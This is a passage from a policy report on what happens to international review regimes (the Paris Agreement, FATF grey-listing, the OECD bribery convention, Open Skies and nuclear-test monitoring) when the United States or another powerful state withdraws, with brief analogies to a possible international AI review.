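### Kyoto and the first exit from Paris

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol went much further, setting binding emissions targets for industrialised countries but none for developing ones. President Bill Clinton signed it in 1998, but many senators objected that China and India were exempt, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001 (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026).

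The protocol could enter into force only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 per cent, so without it the protocol would fail if many other large emitters stayed out. Knowing this, Russia, Japan and Canada bargained for more generous credit for their forests. Russia's ratification brought the protocol into force in 2005.

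Kyoto survived as an institution, but only with weaker targets, and some countries followed the United States. Australia refused to ratify until 2007. Canada, which was going to miss its target by a wide margin, announced its withdrawal in 2011. Japan and Russia stayed in but refused new targets for the period after 2012. The countries that accepted targets for that period produced only about 15 per cent of global emissions. The United States was not the only cause, since Canada and Japan also complained about the lack of targets for China, which by then had become the largest emitter.

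The first US exit from the Paris Agreement, by contrast, lasted only 107 days. President Donald Trump announced it in June 2017, but the agreement's three-year bar on withdrawal prevented him from giving notice until November 2019. The exit took effect a year later, the day after the presidential election that Joe Biden won. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States returned on 19 February 2021 with a pledge to cut emissions by 50 to 52 per cent, according to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme.

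No other country left in those years. Nicaragua and Syria, the last two holdouts, joined after Trump's announcement. Governments probably found Paris easier to stay in than Kyoto because it let them set their own targets. Canada had to leave Kyoto to avoid formally breaking it, whereas a country that misses its Paris target breaks no rule.

### The legal position in 2026

The second exit was quicker because the three-year bar had expired. According to the UN's notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the United States gave notice on 27 January 2025 and its membership would end on 27 January 2026. ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)* notes that the United States is the only country ever to have left.

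Three weeks before that date, Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the UNFCCC and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. No country had ever tried to leave the UNFCCC. According to the UN's notice, the United States gave notification of its withdrawal from the convention on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. In early December 2026 the United States is therefore outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the convention, and must still report its emissions.

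Carbon Brief notes that the United States had already failed to submit its emissions data in 2025, in breach of the UN climate convention, and that it paid nothing and sent no delegation to that year's talks. Paul Watkinson, a former French negotiator, told Carbon Brief that formally leaving the convention would not change what the United States was likely to do.

Leaving the climate convention could make it harder for the United States to return. The Senate approved the convention by 92 votes to none in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rely on that vote to rejoin. Sue Biniaz, an American lawyer who helped to design the Paris Agreement, is persuaded by the argument that a president could. Joanna Depledge, who studies the negotiations at Cambridge, thinks a new Senate vote would be necessary and that there is "no way back now". No court has ruled on the question.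 Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so if Depledge is right, a president could not repeat Biden's quick return to the agreement.

The IPCC is a body of governments with no membership treaty of its own, so it has no exit procedure, and a government leaves by ceasing to take part. American officials missed the panel's plenary meeting in March 2025, the first the country had missed since the IPCC was founded in 1988, and missed another in October. NASA ended its contract to run the support unit for one of the three working groups. Yet 55 authors from American institutions are working on the next assessment, and universities and charities are raising money for their travel. The US government will have no say over the wording of the reports.

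### Reports and reviews without the United States

By 11 June 2026, countries had filed 133 first transparency reports, according to Jean, which means roughly two-thirds of the parties had reported. Experts had finished reviewing 82 of the reports and had scheduled reviews for 37 more.

The first biennial transparency reports are weaker evidence about the effect of the American exit than they seem, because much of the work on them happened while the United States was still a member. They were due on 31 December 2024, three weeks before Trump returned to office. Countries had filed more than 100 by mid-April 2025, covering about 75 per cent of global emissions in 2020, according to UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025). The second reports, due on 31 December 2026, will be a better test. UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*, a table of filings that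 no longer has a row for the United States, shows that nearly 40 parties had submitted emissions inventories by 20 May.

Countries that have not filed mostly seem to lack staff and money. UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) counted 91 developing countries that had filed first reports by 5 June. Many told the secretariat that they depended on a few trained people or on foreign consultants, and that funding came project by project. If American withdrawal harms their reporting, it will probably do so by reducing that funding, but a poor country's failure to file would not by itself show whether lost funding was the cause.

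Argentina followed the United States out of the World Health Organization, but in June 2026 it presented its climate report and took questions along with everyone else.

The direct loss of coverage is the American share of global emissions, about a tenth. Robbie Andrew, a Norwegian researcher, told Carbon Brief that outsiders can still "get pretty close" to official figures for carbon dioxide by using American energy statistics. Emissions from farming and forests, and of other gases, are much harder to estimate, and the government could stop publishing the energy statistics too. Outsiders would learn less about AI from similar observation, because satellite images of a data centre don't show what its models do.

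### Pledges and emissions

New pledges were due in February 2025, and most governments were late. IISD, a Canadian research institute, reported that 86 had arrived by November and that together they would put global emissions in 2035 about 12 per cent below the 2019 level. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares such pledges with what the Paris goals require. Current pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), but returning to 1.5°C of warming by the end of the century, after the smallest overshoot still possible, would take a 45 per cent cut.

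In its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), UNEP expected the American withdrawal to add 0.1°C to projected warming. *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that a year later UNEP projected 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if every country keeps its pledge. This was 0.1°C more than before, and UNEP attributed the increase to the American withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions. The projection based on policies already in place stayed at 2.8°C.

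Emissions data do not yet suggest that other countries are reducing their own efforts in response. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, and Borenstein reports that every other economy in the top 20 either cut its emissions or slowed their growth. But one year is a short time in energy policy, and power stations that opened or closed in 2025 reflect decisions made long before the exit.

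### Who paid

The United States is supposed to cover 22 per cent of the UNFCCC's core budget. In January 2025 Michael Bloomberg, the American billionaire, promised that his charity and other funders would pay instead, according to Climate Home News' *After Trump's pullback, Bloomberg promises to fill US funding gap*. Despite the American departure, the remaining members then agreed to raise the core budget by 10 per cent, to €81.5 million over two years, and China's share rose from 15 to 20 per cent, according to ThePrint.

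By the end of June 2026, the secretariat's core budget for the year was only 67 per cent funded (UNFCCC, 2026). The secretariat also runs a separate fund for projects, which relies on donations. UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026) lists $37.0 million received by the end of August, including $12.05 million from Bloomberg's charity and about $0.3 million from China. Private foundations together gave just over half of the total. Their donations have kept the work going, but foundations can withdraw funding faster than parliaments can.

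The IPCC has lost US funding before. The United States has provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions since the panel began, some $67 million. When Trump cut the funding in 2017, other countries gave more, and the United States later resumed paying. This time, the panel warned in October 2025 of an "accelerating decline" in contributions.

None of these sums is large. The American share of the 2026 core budget is about €9 million, which a single wealthy donor can cover. Helping developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change involves much larger sums. The United States cancelled $4 billion that it had pledged to the Green Climate Fund, and *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) found that public pledges for these purposes had dropped by more than 70 per cent in 2026. Nobody has offered to replace the lost funding.

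### Negotiating without the United States

When Trump announced that the US would leave the convention, its head described all other nations as "stepping forward together" (Stiell, 2026, *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy*). China, the European Union and Canada hosted a climate meeting in Brussels in June, where China's environment minister promised that the absence of some countries would not slow the process, according to the Thai news site RYT9.

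In November the annual summit, COP31 in Antalya, ended without its main agreement. The EU, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft that did not clearly refer to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). A small group had blocked such language, according to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), which a small group can do under the consensus rule.

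The record doesn't show whether the American absence was to blame. Carbon Brief had quoted Biniaz in January as warning that the United States often acted as a "broker" and that agreement might be harder without it. Jake Schmidt, of an American environmental group, expected agreement to be easier without it, because Trump's negotiators would only have caused trouble. The United States also missed the 2025 summit in Brazil, where governments still adopted a joint decision, though it left out fossil fuels, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). Governments had been arguing about fossil fuels long before either US withdrawal.

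A powerful state can also obstruct others after it has stopped cooperating. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries and negotiators that backed an International Maritime Organization plan to cut emissions from shipping. Governments delayed the plan. The United States was still a member of the organization, but a state can make such threats without being a member.

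### A model of who stays

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), by the economist Scott Barrett, gives a standard answer to why other countries would keep cutting emissions after the United States leaves. Barrett models which agreements are self-enforcing when every state considers only its own gains, and a simple version of the model needs only a few numbers.

In a hypothetical group of ten equal states, cutting emissions costs a state 2.5 and gives all ten states a benefit of 1 each. No state will cut alone, because it would pay 2.5 to gain 1. If all ten cut, each gains 10 and pays 2.5, which leaves 7.5. But if one state stopped while the others continued, it would pay nothing and still gain 9.

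Suppose instead that only three states sign an agreement. Each receives 3 at a cost of 2.5, so it gains 0.5. If one leaves, the other two would each receive 2 at a cost of 2.5, so they stop cutting as well and everyone ends up with nothing. Each member therefore prefers to stay. A fourth state prefers to remain outside, because it gets 3 without cutting and would get only 1.5 (4 minus 2.5) by joining. The agreement is stable at three members, who make 3 of the 10 possible cuts.

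The example now adds a large state whose emissions cuts are worth those of seven small states. It cuts emissions because its own voters want it to, whatever the other states do. Then an election changes its policy, and it stops cutting.

| | Large state cutting | Large state gone |
|---|---|---|
| States cutting | 4 | 3 |
| Total cuts | 10 | 3 |
| Gain to each small member | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain to a small member that quits | 7 | 0 |

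A small member is better off staying by 0.5 in both columns. The large state's exit harms it badly but gives it no new reason to leave, because the large state made its cuts whether or not the small state made its own. The small coalition therefore survives, but total cuts fall by 70 per cent.

A powerful member's departure does far more damage if that member was keeping the others in than if it merely contributed a lot. Suppose the large state had said that it would stop cutting unless all ten small states joined. Each small state would then gain 17 minus 2.5, or 14.5, by staying and at most 9 by quitting, so all ten would stay. Once the large state leaves, that threat is gone. Each of the ten remaining states gains 7.5 by staying and 9 by quitting, and states keep leaving until three remain and total cuts have fallen from 17 to 3.

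Barrett concluded that agreements with many members tend to last only where they achieve little more than the members would have done separately. Paris reporting fits this description fairly well. If a transparency report brings a government more in better data and easier access to funds than it costs to write, the government will write it whatever others do. For the same reason, an AI review could keep most of its members after a US exit if it gave them testing methods they wanted anyway.

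### How people respond to a defector

Barrett treats states as purely calculating. To find out whether voters think this way, Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries for *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), asking how to respond to other countries' use of fossil fuels. They found little support for cutting fossil fuel use only if others did. Respondents preferred to punish polluters in other ways, through economic sanctions or public criticism, especially when the polluter was violating a treaty.

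So a government that wants to copy an American exit can't assume that its voters want to leave too. The finding about treaties is less reassuring, because a state that has formally withdrawn isn't violating anything and may escape some of the anger it would face for cheating as a member. Surveys are also limited because respondents lose nothing by giving a principled answer. Governments also hear from steelmakers who compete with American ones.

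Fear of a catastrophe might hold a group together better than voters or calculation. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012) reports a test of this in a laboratory game that groups of ten played for real money. Players decided how much to contribute to a common pool, and if the total fell short of a threshold, everyone suffered a large loss. When the players knew the threshold was 150, groups almost always avoided the loss. When it could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

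No player left that game, but the effect of a departure can be calculated. With a known threshold of 150, ten players sharing equally must each give 15. If one leaves, the other nine must each give about 17, which is a larger share but still worth giving. If the player who leaves was supposed to provide half the total, the rest may be unable to reach 150, and then contributing makes no sense. Climate change and AI are both closer to the version of the game with an uncertain threshold. Scientists cannot say exactly where the dangerous climate thresholds lie, and people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI do not agree on which capability would cause it.

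Håkon Sælen and colleagues simulated the US exit in *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement* (2020). In their computer model, countries make pledges, keep them to varying degrees, watch what the others do and adjust. The effect of the exit depended heavily on how strongly countries responded to one another's pledges and actions. Even with the United States in the agreement, warming stayed below 2°C only under a narrow set of conditions, and a temporary US absence made that set considerably narrower. The other countries would have to raise their targets at the first opportunity, keep almost all of their pledges and continue to trust the agreement.

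In the simulation, the exit at first mainly raised American emissions, but it eventually did more harm by raising other countries' emissions, as they gradually responded to the lower effort. Tingley and Tomz's respondents give some reason to doubt that governments will respond so strongly. The emissions figures for 2025 show only the first stage. That year's late and modest pledges could be an early sign of the second stage, or just the usual reluctance. The next full round of pledges is not due until 2030.

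## Reviews of money laundering and foreign bribery

If a country tolerates money laundering, foreign banks may charge its companies more or refuse to deal with them, whereas a country that stops cutting its emissions still benefits from other countries' cuts. The banks are guided partly by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which reviews governments' rules against money laundering and names governments whose rules fall short. The OECD reviews whether governments punish companies that bribe foreign officials, but a bad report brings hardly any commercial penalty.

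The United States helped found both reviews, and neither the FATF nor the OECD was among the 66 bodies that Trump ordered the country to leave in January 2026. But it had paused enforcement of its own foreign-bribery law in February 2025. The bribery review therefore shows what happens when a powerful state stays a member but stops doing what it promised.

### From evaluation to grey list

The Group of Seven rich democracies set up the FATF in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. It has about 40 members, and nine regional bodies apply its non-binding standards almost everywhere else.

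Roughly once a decade, a team from other governments and international bodies carries out a "mutual evaluation" of each country. The team compares the country's laws with the standards and grades them on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. It then visits the country to judge whether the laws work in practice. The country comments on a draft report, the members discuss it at a plenary meeting, and the FATF publishes the final version.

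A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for listing, but it first gets time to improve. If it improves too little, the FATF places it under "increased monitoring", better known as the grey list. According to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), a country on this list has committed to fix its weaknesses by agreed dates. The black list is for worse cases. The FATF has called for countermeasures, such as restricting transactions, against only Iran and North Korea.

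The grey list carries no sanctions, but it can still cost a country money because of how banks respond to it, as Julia Morse, a political scientist who has studied the list, explained in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. Regulators fine banks that fail to check their customers, and these fines came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. Banks therefore score customers for risk, partly by country. Nobody agrees on how to measure a country's risk, so an official list is convenient. Customers in a listed country face more questions, slower payments and higher fees, and some foreign banks stop doing business there. The country's own banks then lobby their government for stricter rules, which banks rarely do.

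### What listing changes

Morse (2019) tested this argument in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*. She examined whether listing led countries to criminalise terrorist financing and whether it reduced lending by foreign banks. Using quarterly data from 2010 to 2015, she compared lending to each country on and off the list and found that it was about 14 per cent lower when the country was listed.

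According to the later figures in Morse's talk, about 20 per cent of the countries that the FATF never listed had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, but none of the countries it later listed did. Five years after listing, nearly all the listed countries had such laws, while an unlisted country had about a 25 per cent chance of adopting them over the same period. Germany and Brazil, which were unlisted, moved more slowly than some listed countries. Listed countries had more room to improve because the FATF lists countries with weak laws, but that alone doesn't explain why they overtook the others.

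The evidence on bank lending is more mixed. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned whether banks punish listed countries. Morse's lending estimate rests on only 10 of the 47 countries listed in those years, because data for the others are missing. The estimated fall in lending shrinks to 2 or 3 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero, when the sample includes all 47 and another 88 countries that the FATF never listed. Banks also have many other lists to consult, and they buy detailed reports on individual customers.

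Other researchers do find harm. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, used the exact dates of FATF announcements to estimate that grey-listing cut inflows of money by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss.

Nershi (2021), in *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*, examined an older blacklist, which the FATF began in 2000. She compared each listed country with a weighted average of similar countries to estimate what would have happened without the listing. In a third of cases, listing contributed to lower GDP per person over the next decade. It mostly harmed wealthier countries with large service sectors and had little effect on poor ones.

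So governments changed their laws even though many of them may have lost little. Fear of a penalty can apparently have much of the effect of a real one. That fear might not last if a large economy stayed on the list for years without visible harm.

### Who can afford a bad grade

The FATF has also put pressure on its own members. It threatened to remove Austria, which then dropped a financial secrecy law, and it got Turkey to change its rules by threatening suspension. At least eighteen US allies have been on the FATF's list, as Zerden (2022) pointed out in a review of Morse's book, so the list is not simply an American tool against rivals.

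Still, the list mostly names countries with little financial power. Nearly all of them are in the Global South, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. Yet Nershi cites field experiments in which compliance with customer checks was only 30 per cent in the United States and 52 per cent in the United Kingdom. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a rule that would have made them report their real owners, although under the FATF's standards governments should have access to this information.

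A bank can stop serving a small country at little cost to itself. Vanuatu and Nauru each had a period when no foreign bank would deal with them. No large international bank could cut off the United States, because so much of the world's trade and lending is in dollars.

The FATF's treatment of Russia shows another limit. Russia was on the first blacklist in 2000, changed its laws and became a member in the 2002–03 session. On 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the FATF suspended it. Russia was the first member to be suspended, according to Debevoise's *FATF Suspends the Russian Federation's Membership* (2023). It no longer has a part in running the organization, but it must still apply the standards and pay its dues, as FATF (2024) confirmed, and it keeps its seat in the Eurasian Group, one of the regional bodies.

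The FATF was still updating its lists in June 2026. But it had less to threaten Russia with, because Western sanctions had already cut major Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. In 2024 the FATF warned of Russia's growing financial links with countries under countermeasures. A state that has already lost access to the main markets has less reason to obey their rules, and some reason to trade with others in the same position.

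Aviation safety reviews also rely on access to a large market. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration has assessed whether other countries' regulators supervise their airlines to international standards. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight codes. Mexico failed in May 2021 and regained the top rating in September 2023, after changing its aviation law. Mexico's government could have rated the United States in return, but closing Mexican routes to American airlines would have hurt Mexico badly too, and a small country's rating would have had little effect.

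### The bribery convention and its reviews

In 1977 the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) made it a crime for US companies to bribe foreign officials. This put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals that could still pay bribes. In 1988 Congress required the president to seek an agreement with other OECD members, and the Anti-Bribery Convention followed in 1997. The convention's original members accounted for 85 per cent of the world's overseas direct investment. It now has 46 members, according to the International Bar Association article *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*.

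Countries can free ride on the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention as they can on a climate agreement, so its members review one another through the OECD Working Group on Bribery. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017) describes how these reviews became more demanding. Phase 1, from 1997, compared the wording of each country's law with the convention. Phase 2, from 2002, examined how governments applied those laws, though still largely on paper. In Phase 3, from 2010 to 2015, reviewers visited each country and asked what it had done about particular companies. They criticised Australia because only one of 28 referrals to its federal police had led to prosecutions.

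The bribery group adopts its reports by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can't block its own report. In the human rights review, by contrast, the United States has avoided a report by staying away. But the bribery group can't impose penalties. Its former chair, Drago Kos, said that it relies on countries caring about their image, and that governments that don't care may do little.

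### Asking companies in Vietnam about bribes

Jensen and Malesky used surveys of foreign firms in Vietnam from 2010 to 2016 to find out whether the reviews changed what companies did. About 59 per cent of the foreign investors came from convention members, such as Japan and South Korea. Most of the others came from non-members, such as Taiwan and Singapore.

Asking firms directly about bribes would have given misleading answers, because a fall in reported bribes could have meant that more firms were hiding them. When Phase 3 raised the risk of prosecution, the share of members' firms that refused to answer a direct question about bribery rose from 26 to 33 per cent.

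Jensen and Malesky therefore used a list experiment, which estimates how many firms have paid bribes without requiring any firm to admit it. A random half of the firms saw a list of three harmless ways to speed up a business licence, such as hiring a local law firm, and reported only how many they had used. The other half saw the same list with a fourth item, paying an "informal charge". The first group averaged 1.629 activities and the second 1.882. Since the groups were otherwise alike, the difference of 0.253 means that about 25 per cent of firms had paid a bribe.

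They then compared firms that entered Vietnam before Phase 3 with firms that entered after it began.

| Home country of firm | Paid a bribe, entered before 2010 | Paid a bribe, entered from 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Convention member | 30% | about 22% |
| Non-member | 21% | about 27% |

Bribery fell by 8 points among members' firms and rose by 6 among other firms, a relative fall of 14 points. After adjusting for industry, survey year and the firms' characteristics, Jensen and Malesky estimated a relative fall of 19.3 points.

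The result depended heavily on enforcement. Firms from member countries that had not investigated or punished anyone bribed about as often as before. Among firms whose home government had taken at least some action, bribery fell by 22.5 percentage points relative to firms from non-member countries. Non-members' firms had become 14.4 points more likely to bribe, so the actual fall was about 8 points. Review alone seems to have kept bribery from growing, while enforcement was needed to reduce it.

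These estimates assume that members' firms would otherwise have followed the same upward trend as non-members' firms, which nobody can check. The experiment also missed bribes paid through an intermediary, and a company worried about prosecution might well switch to one. Jensen and Malesky could not compare behaviour before and after Phase 3 on bribes for government contracts, which involve more money.

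Some of the bribery may have moved to firms outside the rules. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) studied this "regulatory leakage", in which restraint by some firms encourages bribery by others. According to the Duke Center for International Development, bribery by non-members' firms rose enough to cancel out the fall among members' firms. A review that leaves out a large competitor could therefore improve the conduct of everyone it covers without reducing the total harm.

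### The American pause

On 10 February 2025 Trump ordered a 180-day pause in enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. Prosecutors could not open new investigations or enforcement actions without the approval of the attorney general, Pamela Bondi, who could also extend the pause, according to IBA's *US presidency*. According to its title, the order was meant to further American economic and national security. Under Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, national economic interest must not influence bribery investigations.

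The Justice Department issued new guidelines in June 2025, before the 180 days were up. They directed prosecutors towards bribery that involves drug cartels, costs American companies business or threatens national security, and away from routine business practices abroad. Several trials of individuals remained scheduled for 2026. The United States therefore still enforces its law, but more selectively, partly for the economic reasons that Article 5 rules out.

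American enforcement had been falling for years before the pause. JURIST's *Trump administration pauses prosecutions of individuals and entities bribing foreign officials* (2025) reports that the Justice Department counted 65 enforcement actions in 2019 and 24 in 2024. The fair baseline for judging the pause is the 2022 to 2024 average of about 21 a year, because a comparison with 2019 would exaggerate the pause's effect.

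Former officials quickly objected. Kos, his predecessor Mark Pieth and Nicola Bonucci, who had overseen the drafting of the convention, joined others in warning Bondi by letter that weaker enforcement would expose American companies to more demands for bribes. Global Finance attributed what appears to be the same letter to the OECD itself, which would overstate the organization's response. Transparency International (2025), the anti-corruption campaign group, wrote to the Working Group on 19 February to express concern ahead of the Working Group's March meeting. The Working Group could question the United States and publish criticism, but it could not make Bondi reopen a case.

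Other governments have tried to keep enforcement going. In March 2025, prosecutors from the United Kingdom, France and Switzerland formed a joint taskforce on international bribery. Case totals up to late 2026 are weak evidence of whether such efforts have made up for the American pause, because foreign-bribery investigations often take years and many cases now reaching court began before the pause.

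Replacing the United States will be difficult. After Phase 3 began, the OECD's secretary-general acknowledged that more than half of the members had done little or nothing to enforce the convention. The FCPA also covers foreign companies that list their shares in the United States, so American prosecutors could punish a company whose own government ignored its bribes. The Japanese and Korean firms in Vietnam had little to fear from prosecutors at home. If the risk of prosecution abroad helped restrain them, the American pause could also weaken the convention's effect on other members' companies.

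### Market access and powerful states

Small countries probably put up with FATF reviews because they need market access. Panama's banks need foreign partners, and the Philippines depends on money that its citizens abroad send home. Neither country could easily replace those links if it left. The United States would likely stay in the FATF for a different reason, which is that membership lets it help write rules that it has unusual power to enforce on others.

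The United States might still not obey those rules itself. The bribery convention had no market penalty to keep American prosecutors enforcing it, and it is hard to see which member could have imposed one. The European Union's market is large enough to matter, and its members could, for example, exclude companies from public contracts when their home governments don't enforce the convention. But European companies also sell to the United States, which could retaliate. Collective pressure would work best if governments agreed on it before a powerful member left, while that member still wanted something from them.

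The same imbalance would affect proposals to make AI trade or access to advanced chips depend on compliance. Such a rule could put pressure on countries that have to import chips, but much less on the United States, whose companies design the best ones.

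## Open Skies flights and nuclear-test sensors

Arms monitoring relies on access that a state grants or on signals that others can record from outside its borders, because banks can't make a nuclear power admit inspectors by charging it more for loans. The Open Skies Treaty relied on access, since it let members fly over one another's territory and take photographs. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, and the remaining members have little left to observe. The sensors that detect nuclear tests rely more on signals, and they are still running even though the test-ban treaty has never entered into force, the United States never ratified it and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

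### How the flights worked

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's reconnaissance aircraft fly over their territory. The Soviet Union rejected the idea as a cover for spying. President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*, and NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact began negotiating the following year. The treaty entered into force in 2002 and had 34 members across Europe, North America and northern Asia before the two exits.

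Each member had a passive quota, the number of flights it had to accept, and an active quota, the number it could make over others. Riddle, a site on Russian affairs, explains that the two corresponded, so a country that wanted to fly over others also had to accept flights over its own territory. The United States had a quota of 42 flights a year. Russia and Belarus, which counted as one member, shared another 42.

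Every autumn the members had to agree unanimously on who would fly over whom the following year, so even a small member had a veto. Flights stopped in 2018 because Georgia refused any plan that included a Russian flight over its territory, according to BITS (2018), a research centre in Berlin. They resumed in 2019 after the members agreed on a slightly different plan.

The Open Skies Treaty opened all of a member's territory to observation flights, including its military bases. The observing country had to give at least 72 hours' notice before its aircraft arrived, and it handed over a flight plan after landing. This left the host little time to hide something as large as a tank division. Officers from both countries flew together.

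The treaty also allowed the aircraft to carry still cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and a type of radar, but by 2021 only the cameras were in use, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. Other members inspected each aircraft and its sensors before it could fly, so a host knew that the cameras' resolution was no finer than the treaty's limit of 30 centimetres, which is enough to distinguish a tank from a lorry.

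The observing and observed countries both kept the images, and any other member could buy a copy. Members made more than 1,500 flights. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, considers the flights most useful to small and medium-sized European states without satellites. The United States had excellent satellites, so it had less to lose by leaving.

### The American exit and Russia's demand

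President Trump announced the American withdrawal in May 2020, and it took effect on 22 November. The main reason his administration gave was that Russia was breaking the rules. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group, Russia refused flights within 10 kilometres of its border with Georgia, limited how far aircraft could fly over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and set altitude restrictions over Moscow. The Center also lists a ban on flights over Chechnya, but by Riddle's account the members had settled that dispute in 2016. The restrictions affected a small part of Russia, but by leaving, the United States gave up its flights over the whole country.

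America's allies stayed in the treaty. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, called the withdrawal wrong and promised to keep carrying out the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions*. The United States had paid more than 12 per cent of the budget of the treaty's commission, supplied technical experts and often taken allies along on its own aircraft, as Graef (2020) explained before the exit took effect. Other members could replace the money and the aircraft, but Graef thought the treaty's survival depended on keeping Russia in.

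The American exit had left Russia with a worse bargain. Russia could no longer fly over the United States, while America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass their photographs to Washington. The United States would then be free riding on the treaty, getting photographs of Russia without opening its own territory to flights.

On 12 November 2020 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, demanded that the remaining members make legally binding promises to allow flights over all their territory, including areas with American bases, and not to give the United States data from flights over Russia. Russia submitted a draft decision to the treaty's commission, which planned to discuss it on 25 January. On 22 December Russia told the other members that it would begin to withdraw unless they accepted the draft before 1 January. Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum but offered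 to keep talking in the commission. Russia announced on 15 January 2021 that it was beginning to withdraw.

It is hard to tell whether those promises would have kept Russia in. Russian officials said for months that they might reconsider if the United States clearly committed to returning, which suggests that the lost access mattered to them. Yet Russia had already stopped its own flights and imposed quarantine rules that made foreign missions almost impossible, and it ruled out any special procedure to ease an American return. It also gave the other members ten days, over Christmas, to answer a demand that was due for discussion in January. Even a signed promise would have been hard for Russia to check, because a government can copy a photograph without Russia knowing.

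As a candidate, Joe Biden had condemned the American withdrawal, but on 27 May 2021 his administration told Russia that it would not rejoin. In a memo to allies, the State Department had argued that returning to a treaty Russia was violating would send the "wrong message". Rejoining would also have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate or a legally doubtful way around it, and the air force was already sending the two American observation aircraft to storage in Arizona. Vladimir Putin signed Russia's withdrawal law eleven days after Biden's refusal, and the withdrawal took effect on 18 December 2021.

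### What is left to photograph

The treaty has survived as an institution. The *Open Skies Consultative Commission* page of the OSCE, the European security organization that hosts the commission's meetings in Vienna, lists 32 members and describes monthly plenary sessions.

It is much less clear whether the members still make any treaty flights. In October 2021 they failed to agree on quotas for 2022, and they still had no agreement at the end of that year. Some had even applied to fly over Russia, which was about to leave the treaty and declined. Few members were equipped to fly. Eight had certified aircraft with sensors, but Bulgaria had stopped flying, Canada and France shared a single set of sensors, and Sweden had decided to stop leasing out its aircraft. New German and Romanian aircraft were due in late 2022 at the earliest.

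The bigger difficulty is that few places worth photographing are left. NATO members do not fly over one another, so without Russia they would mainly want to observe Belarus and Ukraine, and perhaps Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina. Belarus had relied on Russian aircraft and planned neither to make nor to accept flights in 2022. Ukraine has been at war since February of that year. Canada had made more than half of its flights over Russia and Belarus, and would now have to send an aircraft across the Atlantic mainly to photograph friendly countries.

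Open Skies kept 32 of its 34 members but lost access to the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus. Commercial satellites can now photograph Russia in comparable detail, so the remaining members can still see a good deal. But Russian officers are no longer on board to confirm where and when each picture was taken, and members no longer share a single set of images that both sides accept.

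### Four kinds of sensor

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, whatever its size or purpose. President Bill Clinton signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 1996, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recalls. To check compliance, the treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives their status at the end of 2025. (CTBTO is the abbreviation of the test-ban organization in Vienna.)

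| Type of station | What it records | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves in the ground, continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Waves in the ground, sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |

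With the 14 certified laboratories, 307 of the 337 planned facilities met the organization's standards.

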